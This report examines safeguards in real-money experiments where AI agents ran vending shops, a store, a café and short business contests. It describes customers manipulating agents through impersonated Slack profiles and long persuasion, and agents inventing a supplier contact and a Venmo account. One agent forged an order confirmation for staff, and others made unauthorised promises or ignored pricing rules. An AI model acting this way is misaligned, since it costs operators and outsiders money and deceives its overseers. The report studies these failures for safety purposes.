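# Safeguards and their failures in experiments that gave AI agents real money

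## What were the experiments, and what could each agent do?

Since the spring of 2025, a few organisations have let AI systems run shops, raise charity donations and start businesses with real money. One of the first systems managed a small fridge in an office lunchroom. Later ones hired baristas and sent invoices to strangers. The organisation that runs an experiment, called its operator, is responsible for what the AI buys, promises and sends. Operators have therefore built safeguards, such as accounts that hold a fixed sum, people who approve purchases, written rules, and staff who read the messages. Some safeguards stopped real attempts at harm, while others failed. In a few cases, no harm occurred mainly because the AI was too inept to cause it.

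### How an agent works

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act over hours or weeks rather than only answer. The model itself takes in text and images and outputs text. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop in one of the experiments. Software sends the model a prompt describing its situation and available tools. The model replies in a fixed format that calls a tool, for example to click at certain coordinates or send a message to a group chat. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and puts it into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. A shopkeeping agent works in the same way but with different tools (a web search, a checkout whose prices it can change, and a chat channel with customers).

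An agent's scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and software around the model. The agent can do only what the scaffolding allows. Without a payment tool, for example, it can ask for a purchase but cannot make one. A broader tool, such as an unlocked computer with a web browser, lets an agent do most of what a person at a desk can do, including things the operator never thought of.

A model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. Weeks of trading will exceed it, so the operators have their agents keep notes. In the AI Village, the scaffolding prompts an agent about every 40 actions to write down what it should remember, and the agent then starts a new session with those notes. Some information gets lost. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes and never tweet again. The operator's standing rules remain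 because the software puts them into every prompt, but a promise to a customer or a correction from a member of staff may survive only if the agent wrote it down.

### From simulated shops to real ones

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates AI safety, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a 2026 ranking with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. The test is easy to repeat and harms nobody, but it includes only the problems its designers put in, and real customers create others.

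Anthropic's *Project Vend* presents a physical shop as the logical next step after the simulation. The people behind the AI Village preferred open-ended goals on the real internet for a similar reason. They wrote in their review of 2025 that standard benchmarks test narrow capabilities in controlled settings. Andon Labs states the safety purpose most directly in its *Safety Report* (2025), giving the aim as exposing problems in autonomous organisations before they can cause widespread harm.

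Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile at the start-up investor, describes a more ambitious long-term aim of organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In August 2025, however, a person still completed every purchase, and Andon Labs planned to keep people at high-stakes steps until it was certain that its models and controls could withstand manipulation. Its 2026 projects gave the agents much more freedom.

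### The experiments

Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the first phase of Project Vend for about a month in the spring of 2025. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed a fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. The companies wanted to find out whether a model could do economic work for weeks without a person stepping in.

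Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase, which tested whether newer models and better tools would fix a business that had lost money. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent a web browser, a customer database and a tool for creating payment links, so that it could collect money before anyone ordered the goods. Anthropic added no new defences against customers who tried to manipulate the agent. A second agent, with the title of CEO, managed the first.

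By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Six language models had run them, serving more than 500 users. The company's findings appear to overlap with Anthropic's, because both accounts describe a CEO agent and agents that traded as "Vendings and Stuff". Treating the two accounts as independent evidence would probably count some incidents twice.

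The AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest, started on 1 April 2025 with four agents that each had their own computer and shared a group chat. Their first goal was to raise as much money as they could for a charity of their choice, and they worked on it for about two hours a day for 30 days. The agents held no money, though in its launch post AI Village mentioned giving them some as an idea for the future. The project has continued every weekday since, with new goals and now more than fifteen agents.

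In April 2026 Andon Labs went from having agents run fridges to having them run a shop and a café. An agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the concept, set prices, found stock and hired staff for the shop, Andon Market, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The café, in Stockholm, was run by an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini. People brew and serve the coffee and Mona oversees almost everything else, according to PBS's *The barista is human* (2026). UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* puts the café's initial budget at more than $21,000.

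Bottleneck Labs did the most to let agents act without going through people. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment that gave seven agents, each on a different model, 72 hours, an unlocked Mac mini, a bank account with $300 in it, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. The prompt told them to make as much money as they could. The experiment was a larger version of a 24-hour trial of a single agent, described in *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. Both tested whether an agent could produce a company's results if it had a company's ordinary equipment.

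The most recent experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and started five businesses, competing for profit. Every business received resources including $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules included a ban on cold outreach (messages to people who have not asked to hear from the sender). The terms also excluded human help, although Faisal reports that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that people did some tasks.

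| Experiment | Operator | Date | Money available | Could the agent pay by itself? | Could it contact outsiders? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Spring 2025, about a month | A starting balance (the published prompt omits the figure) | No | No: its email tool could not send real emails | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic and Andon Labs | 2025, reported in December | The shops' running balance | No: it had no payment interface | Customers on Slack; Anthropic does not describe the rules for outside email | Anthropic and Andon Labs |
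| Seven office machines | Andon Labs | By August 2025 | The shops' balances; sales above $14,000 in all | No: a person made the final purchase | By email, with human review | Andon Labs |
| AI Village | AI Digest | From 1 April 2025 | None at launch; donors gave through a fundraising page | No, in the first fundraiser | Yes at first; later only with staff approval, apart from replies | AI Digest, which can pause the Village or retire an agent |
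| Andon Market | Andon Labs | From April 2026 | $100,000 | Yes, with a company credit card | Yes, including job applicants and suppliers | Andon Labs, the staff's legal employer |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | From mid-April 2026 | More than $21,000 | It managed the stock out of the café's budget | Yes, including job applicants | Andon Labs |
| Seven-business trial | Bottleneck Labs | August 2026, 72 hours | $300 per agent | Yes, from its own bank account | Yes, up to the email services' sending limits | Bottleneck Labs' staff |
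| Make Me a Million-Bench | Andon Labs | From 30 November 2026, 77 hours | $1,000 per business | Yes, with a debit card | By email, but the rules barred cold outreach | Andon Labs |

Some safeguards protected workers from an agent's bad decisions without switching the agent off. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the people Luna hired and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by Luna cannot by itself cost them their wages. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Andon Labs' staff said they would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary at the café.

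The experiments also differ in how hard people tried to break them. The people around the office machines built AI for a living and enjoyed red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at each site. The company concedes that this made the experiments somewhat less realistic, since few corner shops have such customers. The office safeguards were under pressure for months, while those in the two business contests faced about three days of use, mostly by strangers with no particular wish to trick an agent.

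### Five kinds of safeguard

A hard limit is one the agent cannot cross, whatever it decides. Claudius had no payment interface, so it could not spend money even if a customer persuaded it to buy something. For an agent that can pay, an account that holds $300 and allows no overdraft sets a hard limit on spending. A hard limit must cover every way the agent could cause harm, and it is easy to miss one. For example, an agent with a cap on cash can still take on obligations by promising goods, credit or money, and these can cost the operator more than the cash the agent holds. An agent that reaches one email provider's sending limit may find another service that sends email.

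With an approval gate, a person must agree before the agent's action takes effect. In the office shops, the agent picked the goods and a human placed the order. The gate works only if that person has time to look and knows enough to see what is wrong, and if the agent cannot bypass it. Agents in the AI Village have a tool for requesting approval before they contact strangers, and staff judge each request. But the agents also have working Gmail accounts, and by Binksmith's description the prompt tells them to ask first and to hold back after a refusal. An agent that skipped the request could presumably just send the email. Approval by a second model is not an approval gate in this sense. In Project Vend, financial decisions needed approval from a CEO agent, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper whose decisions it approved.

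An instruction is a rule given to the agent in words, such as "do not offer discounts". It takes little effort to write and can cover situations for which nobody has built a gate. It works only if the agent understands the rule as the operator meant it and still follows it when a customer presses it to break the rule. Andon Labs found that agents gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. The ban on cold outreach in Make Me a Million-Bench also appears to have been an instruction, since every business had email and could have used it for outreach.

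Monitoring means reading the agent's messages, reasoning or actions, during the run or after it. Andon Labs' staff read the office shops' Slack conversations, while other language models scanned the agents' output in short overlapping stretches and reported anything suspicious. The person or model monitoring the agent needs enough context to tell true statements from invented ones. Monitoring can prevent harm only if someone with the power to act hears about the problem in time.

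Once an agent has acted, the remaining safeguard is correction. One office shop agent agreed to sell a car for a dollar during a promotion, then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the promotion's orders itself. An operator can also step in and void an invoice that should never have been sent. Correction often can't fully undo the harm, because a stranger who received the invoice may already have spent ten minutes worrying about it. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Bottleneck Labs halted its worst-behaved agent after recipients complained about spam.

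### When a safeguard has held

In this report, a safeguard "held" if someone attempted the harm it was meant to stop and the harm did not happen. The attempt can come from the agent or from a customer who uses social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading the agent into breaking its rules. If no agent ever tries to overspend, for example, there is no evidence whether the limit on its account works, so the limit does not count as having held.

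Monitoring and correction come into play after something has already begun to go wrong, so the standard applies to them a little differently. Monitoring holds if it reveals the attempt early enough for a person to prevent the harm. Correction holds if it prevents the lasting part of the loss. For example, if the operator voids an invoice before anyone pays it, the recipient may be annoyed but has lost no money.

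Sometimes an agent's lack of ability, rather than a safeguard, prevented a bad outcome. During the AI Village's first fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors by email. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, it drafted the whole message, then made up an address because it had none to send it to. The donors received no unwanted email that day, but an agent that knew how to find their addresses would have sent one.

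## How was the agents' money limited?

The simplest way to limit an agent's losses is to give it very little money, but this doesn't limit what the agent can promise. One agent running an office shop had about $1,000 and promised goods that would have cost nearly half a million dollars. The operators used several kinds of limit, each of which covers only part of the possible loss.

| Limit | What it bounds | Who or what enforces it |
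|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | Total purchases, if nobody tops it up | A bank, or whoever keeps the figure |
| Bankruptcy rule in the prompt | Nothing directly, though it may make the agent more careful | The agent |
| Order-size rule in the prompt | The quantity in an order, but not its price | The agent |
| Spending limit per order | The cost of one order, but not the number of orders | The software or person that places the order |
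| Payment before ordering | Losses from customers who never pay | The agent, if it has to remember to ask |
| Donations that go straight to the charity | What the agent could spend or lose, which is nothing | The fundraising page |

### A balance that software enforced

The cash limit worked well in the original vending simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day for its machine. If a model failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row, the software ended the run. Nothing the model wrote could change this. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the rule as ten days without sales and announced that it had closed the business. The software kept charging the fee, even after the model tried to contact the FBI about it.

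The $500 balance was also nearly all a model could lose. The customers were simulated by a demand equation that calculated sales from factors such as price, the day of the week and the weather. They could not haggle or ask for credit, and a model could not run up debts to them.

Project Vend inherited this design. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund says that the first real shop ran on almost exactly the same code, with the simulated parts swapped out. The first version took about three days to build. The founders expected the agent to study sales data and choose snacks. They had not planned for special orders, but people placed them anyway, and the shop got a Venmo account to take payment. Customers could ask for anything in the chat, including credit, which the inherited code had not needed to limit in the simulation.

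### The balance in Project Vend

In the first phase, Claudius's prompt included a starting balance and the warning "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0." It also set a rough limit on orders by giving the capacity of the machine (about 10 products per slot) and the inventory (about 30 of each product), with the instruction "Do not make orders excessively larger than this."

Both rules were instructions, and Anthropic describes no software that would have closed the shop at zero or refused an oversized order. The hard limit was that Claudius had no way to pay anyone. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, without making this apparent to the agent, so a purchase happened only if Andon Labs bought the goods.

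The rule on order size also limited quantity when it should have limited spending. Thirty tungsten cubes (a heavy metal novelty that Anthropic's staff kept requesting) cost far more than thirty cans of cola. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid.

The shop's balance was probably a figure that the operator kept, with real money behind it, rather than a real account. Customers paid real money and Andon Labs bought real stock. But the agent, Claudius, had no payment tool, its code came from a simulation in which the balance was just a number, and Anthropic lists the shop's current balances among the things Claudius had to keep in its notes. Anthropic does not say who kept the official figure, but presumably Andon Labs did, since it handled the purchases.

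Better evidence comes from a newsroom test in November 2025, when Anthropic let reporters in New York try to break the setups from both phases. According to the Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the agent started with $1,000 and was soon "more than $1,000 in the red". Whether that means an overdraft or a total loss of that size, the balance had fallen below zero. A prepaid card with $1,000 on it would have declined the purchase that overdrew the balance. Here, someone else's money must have covered the difference.

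The shop also kept trading. Andon Labs and Anthropic replaced the agent with the phase-two version after the first week, and the experiment ran for three weeks in all. The reporters' version probably still had the bankruptcy rule in its prompt, but if so, the rule did not stop the shop from trading. The newspaper recovered some of the loss by returning a PlayStation 5 that Claudius had bought and given away.

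A bankruptcy rule might still be useful if it makes an agent more careful, but it could also make the agent less careful. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. It found that the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, and that the tools offered as a way out were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. In the Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders describe a milder case from one of their own simulations, in which an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that every dollar mattered, promised a customer a refund for a faulty product and never paid it. These results come from simulations, and the office agents of 2025 were mostly too generous, so the worry applies more to newer models that try harder to make a profit.

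### Agents that could spend

In the newsroom's second version, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 without asking anyone. A per-order limit reduces the damage from one bad purchase, but thirteen $80 orders would cost $1,040, more than the starting balance, so a limit on total spending is also needed.

Later office agents could check out on Amazon by themselves. Backlund describes a purchase that Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, wanted to handle alone, so it told Claudius not to buy the item. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time, and reported the completed order directly underneath it. A chat message can prevent a purchase only if the other agent reads it before paying, whereas software that held the payment would not have depended on that.

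Andon Labs removed the spending limit for Bengt, an agent in the company's office that also had unlimited email and internet access. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, says that staff monitored Bengt closely and made sure it did nothing bad. While training a face-recognition model, Bengt offered to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera. That purchase would have been cheap, but there was no cap on what Bengt could buy while nobody was watching.

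Other agents got real accounts with larger sums. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the agent that runs Andon Market, lists a bank account among its tools. Even when the sum is fixed, the operator can lose all of it. The Stockholm café had used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 within about a month of opening (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

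### Keeping the money out of the agent's hands

An operator can also let an agent ask for money without letting the agent control it. In the AI Village's first fundraiser, donors gave through a fundraising page, so the agents never held any donations they could misspend.

Similarly, customers of Andon Labs' office shops could ask the agents for refunds, but staff made the payments by hand. Once, when staff did not respond for a while, a CEO agent filled its notes with capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis, created many useless tasks and repeatedly recorded that the payment was blocked. Customers had to wait, which is a real drawback of this arrangement, but the agent had no access to the money while it was in that state.

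Custody doesn't protect payments that go to the wrong account. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius for a time told customers to send Venmo payments to an account it had made up. If that account had belonged to a stranger, the stranger would have received the money, and a cap on the shop's balance would not have prevented the loss. The remedy is for software to supply the payment details, so that the agent doesn't write them from memory.

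### Happy Hour

The largest promises in these experiments came from one of Andon Labs' office shops in 2025. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 started a Happy Hour promotion in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. One customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup, was on the menu. The agent enthusiastically said yes and added the truck to a bill with three tungsten cubes at $1 each and a $10 bundle, for a total of $14.

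Another customer found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Ben then asked to buy 1,000 of these credits. The agent first miscalculated this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben asked it to do the math correctly, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000.

Moments later, the agent let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying, so he paid no money of his own. It also deducted $13 for his Happy Hour orders and put his remaining credit at $48,987. A customer had asked the agent to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and it gave Ben ten out of ten for both. Andon Labs thought the agent seemed far more focused on raising those scores than on making a profit.

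After somebody asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent message. It estimated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue and an account balance of about $1,001. It asked whether to revise some of the orders to avoid insolvency, and eventually cancelled those made during Happy Hour.

These figures come from the agent and may be unreliable. In the same message, the agent counted Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", although it had let him pay with credit. If the $1,001 balance included his payment, the shop may have had only about a dollar. The $493,345 is also the agent's estimate, made just after it had been talked out of a correct sum. Even so, the promised goods would have cost about 35 times as much as all seven of Andon Labs' machines had ever taken in sales.

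The cap on the agent's cash did not stop it from promising a customer a Cybertruck for a dollar, because making the promise spent no money. A person still had to place the final order, so Andon Labs was not going to buy the truck by accident, but refusing to buy it would not settle what the shop owed the customer. Andon Labs avoided the loss because it could cancel and because somebody raised the question before anyone tried to collect.

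### What the operator could lose

A simple formula gives the most that an operator could lose, which is its exposure:

E = C + O + R + H

- C is the cash the agent can spend.
- O is the cost of the obligations that the operator must honour.
- R is the running cost, such as the bill for using the model.
- H is the harm to outsiders, whether or not the operator pays for it.

This is a worst case. It assumes that the agent wastes all its cash and that the operator then has to meet the obligations with its own money. A starting balance limits only C.

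Happy Hour's result depends almost entirely on which promises the operator can cancel. The table leaves out R and H, for which Andon Labs gives no figures.

| | Operator can cancel everything | Operator must honour the credit only | Operator must honour everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash (C) | $1,001 | $1,001 | $1,001 |
| Goods already promised (O) | $0 | $0 | $493,345 |
| Ben's unspent credit (O) | $0 | $48,987 | $48,987 |
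| Total | $1,001 | $49,988 | $543,333 |

The table counts Ben's $48,987 of credit at face value, which could overstate or understate its cost to the shop. At normal prices, the goods he could buy with it would cost the shop somewhat less than $48,987. At Happy Hour prices, they could cost it far more, because he could buy 48,987 items for a dollar each, including Cybertrucks.

Andon Labs could cancel its agent's promises more easily than a shop that sells to the public probably could. Its customers were office staff testing the agent for fun, and they could hardly have expected to receive a Cybertruck for $1. Plausible promises may be more dangerous for an operator than absurd ones. Few people would insist on the truck, but someone who bought $50 of credit for $30 in good faith would have a reasonable complaint if the shop refused to honour it.

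An agent can take on an obligation whose size is not fixed in advance. In the second phase of Project Vend, an Anthropic engineer asked to lock in a price for onions to be delivered in January. According to Anthropic, Seymour Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the customer the difference if the market price rose. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the price range the agent had found, the shop would have lost $60. At $2 it would have lost $540, and the terms set no maximum. A low balance would not have prevented the deal, because it required no cash upfront. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

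The cost of running the model can also exceed a business's revenue. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens, the units of text the model's provider charges for, cost as much as or more than the café takes in. An agent can run up this bill without buying anything. Backlund recalls waking to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had spent the whole night sending each other messages and emojis. A daily cap on model usage would have ended that conversation, unlike a cap on the shop's balance.

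Harm to outsiders is the hardest kind of loss to measure in dollars, and the operator may never pay for it. A customer who sends money to an invented Venmo account loses it even if the shop's books balance. Each Bottleneck Labs account held $300, but that did not limit how many invoices an agent could send to strangers.

### Limiting the loss on each order

The payment links in the second phase of Project Vend protected the shop against customers who never paid. Suppose an item costs the shop $100 and the agent quotes $120. If the shop orders first and the customer never pays, it can lose up to $100, less whatever it gets by selling the item to someone else. If the customer pays first, the shop makes $20.

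A payment link makes the customer pay in advance, but it collects whatever price the agent has agreed to. If the agent quotes $20 for an item that cost the shop $100, the shop still loses $80. A payment link during Happy Hour would have collected $1 for the Cybertruck.

Anthropic addressed low prices by changing the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. This should help an agent that is trying to make a profit but has forgotten the purchase price. It does not help much with a special order that the shop has not bought yet. The change only gave Claudius information, and Anthropic does not mention any software that blocked sales below cost. Seymour Cash's rule against pricing below a 50% margin was also only an instruction from one agent to another.

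Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The links and the cost display probably contributed, but Anthropic also changed the models, the prompts and the other tools, so it is hard to say how much.

Refunds and store credits could still get around both measures. After Seymour Cash took over, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. If the shop refunds a special order it has already placed, it is left with an item that nobody has paid for, as it was before payment links. A store credit is a smaller version of the obligation that Ben obtained. Software could limit store credit by refusing to issue more than the customer has paid for in cash, and by refusing to accept credit as payment for more credit. Either of these simple checks would have blocked Ben's deal.

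## What did human approval of purchases and emails stop?

Software can block a store credit that breaks a rule, but only if somebody thought of the rule beforehand. For everything else, the office shops of 2025 relied on people. A person completed the agents' purchases and, once the agents could write to outsiders, read their emails before they went out. These checks stopped a sale of MacBooks at $5 each and a letter to MIT about licensing algorithms, but not the purchases of a PlayStation, a live fish and a large number of metal cubes.

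### How the shop bought something

In both phases of Project Vend, a special order needed staff for the purchase and the restocking, while the agent handled most of the earlier steps.

| Step | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A customer asks for an item on Slack | The same |
| Research | Claudius searches the web | Claudius can also open suppliers' websites to check prices and delivery |
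| Quote | Claudius names a price, sometimes without any research | The prompt tells Claudius to check the price and delivery time first |
| Customer's payment | At the shop's checkout or by Venmo | Claudius can send a payment link before anyone orders |
| Order | Claudius writes to a wholesaler, which is really Andon Labs | Claudius asks a person to buy the item |
| Purchase | Andon Labs buys the item | A person buys the item |
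| Restocking | Andon Labs' staff fill the fridge | People deliver the items and stack the shelves |

In phase one, someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and Anthropic reports that Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Claudius ordered its stock with an email tool that could not send real emails, so the orders went only to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler. Claudius also used the tool to ask for physical help, and Andon Labs' employees came by periodically to restock.

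The email tool was simulated, so no message could reach an outsider, whether or not anybody read it. That made it a hard limit rather than an approval gate. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders, Backlund recalls that Claudius also objected to his short, informal messages. On 1 April, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. With a working email account, it could have drawn real companies into the dispute over Sarah.

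Because of this protection, phase one could not test how Claudius would deal with real suppliers, and the operators had to mislead it. Claudius discovered some of the deception, including that its messages were going over Slack rather than email. Anthropic does not understand what triggered the episode, so it is unclear whether the discovery played any part.

In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius a browser but no payment interface, so that it would always need a person's approval to make a purchase. Before this explicit check, Claudius had only been placing orders with a supplier. The check may not have covered Clothius, an agent Anthropic added to make T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic says Clothius could order the items but not whether a person approved those orders. Later shop agents could complete Amazon checkouts, and it is unclear from the founders' interview with Latent Space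 whether a person still approved each one.

### MacBooks for $5

The clearest case of human approval stopping a bad purchase came from one of Andon Labs' office shops. The software that connected the agent to Slack gave it only users' names, so it could not easily tell apart two people with the same name. Some customers discovered this, created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. According to Andon Labs, nobody ordered the laptops because a person still had to make the final purchase.

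The first failure was in the scaffolding, which gave the agent no reliable way to check who was writing. A more sceptical agent might have doubted that its operator wanted to sell laptops at such a loss, but it still couldn't have confirmed the person's identity. Each Slack account has its own ID, even if its name and photograph are copied from another account. If the scaffolding had passed that ID to the agent, the agent could have distinguished the impostor from the employee.

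The approval requirement then prevented the loss. Andon Labs does not say whether the reviewer recognised the impersonation or objected to the deal itself. Either would have been enough to block the purchase, and a person at Andon Labs could also have asked the real employee. As with the Cybertruck, the requirement stopped the purchase but did not keep the agent from making the promise.

Andon Labs cites this incident as a reason to keep people involved in high-stakes actions. It concedes that better foresight would easily have prevented the trick, but argues that finding every security flaw before deployment is difficult. This is a good argument for human approval, because fixing the Slack integration blocks one kind of impersonation, while a person approving purchases may also notice a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

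Andon Labs' published plan was to wait until it was certain of its defences. Backlund describes a looser plan in the interview. Once the models had improved a bit, the company would give them a spending limit and "just see what happens".

### The email to MIT

By August 2025, Andon Labs' office agents could write to real outsiders, subject to human review. When the interviewer asked Backlund which actions he would have a person check if he could choose only one or two, he put sending emails first. In the setup they were discussing, the agent also ordered stock by email, so a reviewer reading its outgoing messages would see the orders too.

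One customer, pretending to have a $1 million budget, asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to find new algorithms for processing language. The agent drafted an email to a partnership programme at MIT's computer science laboratory. It introduced the shop as "a B2B services company" with a client who wanted such algorithms, and asked for a consultation about licensing terms. Andon Labs rejected the email during human review, before it was sent.

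The agent's judgement failed when it believed the customer's claim about the money and took on a job unrelated to running a vending machine. Andon Labs mentions no instruction against this, so the review may have been the only safeguard against sending MIT an email prompted by a joke.

A reviewer who knew nothing about "Vendings and Stuff" beyond this email could easily have approved it, but Andon Labs' staff knew that the company sold snacks and novelties in offices. The text that Andon Labs published is polite and fairly dull, and universities receive similar enquiries from real companies. It doesn't mention a vending machine or the $1 million. In the interview, Petersson instead describes a vending machine asking for algorithms to restock itself with, a request that almost any reviewer would stop.

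MIT would probably have lost only a few minutes. The incident is good evidence that a well-informed reviewer can stop a foolish email, but it isn't much evidence of whether a reviewer would catch a careful fraud.

### What people let through

Andon Labs could prevent a bad purchase only by refusing to complete it, and it was reluctant to refuse. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that staff were always involved in big purchases but were "lenient" and tried to stay out of the way. They would step in if, for example, somebody had manipulated the agent into buying a titanium cube for $6,000. This leniency was reasonable for an experiment, because an operator that refuses every poor deal will learn little about the agent's business sense. But it meant that human approval mostly guarded against fraud and very large mistakes, and ordinary bad purchases could pass. The metal cubes behind the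 steepest fall in Claudius's net value had also gone through Andon Labs.

Petersson describes another bad purchase in one of the real shops. The agent tried to buy five items at around $500 each but got an error, because the order came to $2,500 and it had only about $1,600. It then bought three, which left it with about $100. The balance was an entry in Andon Labs' database rather than a real bank account, and in this case the software enforced it correctly. But a balance check doesn't test whether a small shop should spend more than 90% of its cash on three items. A person could have objected, and apparently nobody did.

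In the first version of the newsroom test, Joanna Stern had to approve purchases, and she had even less reason to refuse because she was covering the experiment for the Wall Street Journal. Claudius first said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". After days of persuasion by Stern's colleagues, it approved one, along with a live betta fish and bottles of wine, and all arrived.

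In this case the agent gave in first, and human approval then did not stop the purchases. Stern does not explain why they went through, but a reviewer who blocked every strange purchase would have spoiled much of the test. A company that wants approval to limit its losses should choose a reviewer who has a reason to care about those losses.

### Could approval be enough by itself?

The argument for relying on approval alone is that a customer who manipulates the agent for hours must still get the purchase past a reviewer who was not the target of the persuasion. The MacBook incident supports this. But the argument assumes that the reviewer knows what is really going on and has time to think about it, and that the harm is visible in a single request.

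A reviewer often depends on the agent for information, which may be false. One agent described an Amazon ordering tool that it did not have. In a case Backlund describes, another agent falsely told Andon Labs' staff that it had placed an order. When they asked for the confirmation, it sent itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it to them. Backlund is unsure whether to call this deception, since the agent seemed to be trying to justify its earlier claim. The staff already suspected that the order did not exist, but whatever the agent's motive, a reviewer who relied on its paperwork might have accepted the email. It is safer to take prices and order confirmations directly from the seller.

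The agent may also be sincerely mistaken. Backlund says that Claude usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, but always came to believe a story that a customer built up over ten or more. A reviewer who sees only the final request hasn't been influenced by the customer, but also can't see how the customer persuaded the agent.

Careful review becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. Ten agents that each send a request every ten minutes, day and night, would produce 1,440 a day. The operator would have to use six reviewers, slow the agents down, or check less carefully. With seven vending machines, Andon Labs was far from this point, and its staff could still follow almost every customer conversation. Neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic reports testing whether reviewers become less careful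 after approving many harmless requests.

Approving actions one at a time can also hide a loss. Suppose five customers each want an item that costs the shop $150, and the agent promises it to them for $100 each. The reviewer sees five reasonable requests to buy an ordinary product at a normal price, but the shop loses $250 in total. Showing the reviewer the agreed sale price next to the cost would reveal the problem at the first request. That wouldn't help if the agent kept buying stock that sells too slowly, because each purchase might be sensible on its own. The reviewer would need to see the running total and what was already on the shelves.

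Some commitments never reach a reviewer because they involve neither a purchase nor an email. During phase two, an Anthropic employee told Claudius that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO agent would have to approve the job anyway. Requiring human approval for payments might have stopped the wages, but Claudius had already made the offer on Slack.

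By August 2025, Andon Labs had begun to experiment with screening such messages. Petersson says a trusted model edited some of an agent's responses before the software published them, and that the company sometimes blocked responses altogether. He compares this to the work of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy. A model can check far more messages than a person can, but the operator then has to rely on its judgement.

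### What it costs to wait for a person

The delay may have been short during the "nuclear" payment crisis over refunds. The CEO agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote in a note at 7:09 p.m. that its task was blocked. By its own count, it had waited a little over 30 minutes for the staff.

Andon Labs has found that this kind of language escalates as models interact with themselves and each other, and that in extreme cases the sense of urgency stops them from using their tools efficiently. It did not see any model act on the grandiose language by trying to seize power.

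Automatic reminders may have contributed. In the original simulation, the software reminded an agent to continue its mission whenever it failed to use a tool, and Petersson accepts that these repeated messages may have caused some of the breakdowns there. If the CEO agent's software kept these reminders from the simulation's code, it prompted the agent to act when the agent should have waited. An operator could let the agent set a blocked task aside until a person replies, and tell the customer when to expect an answer.

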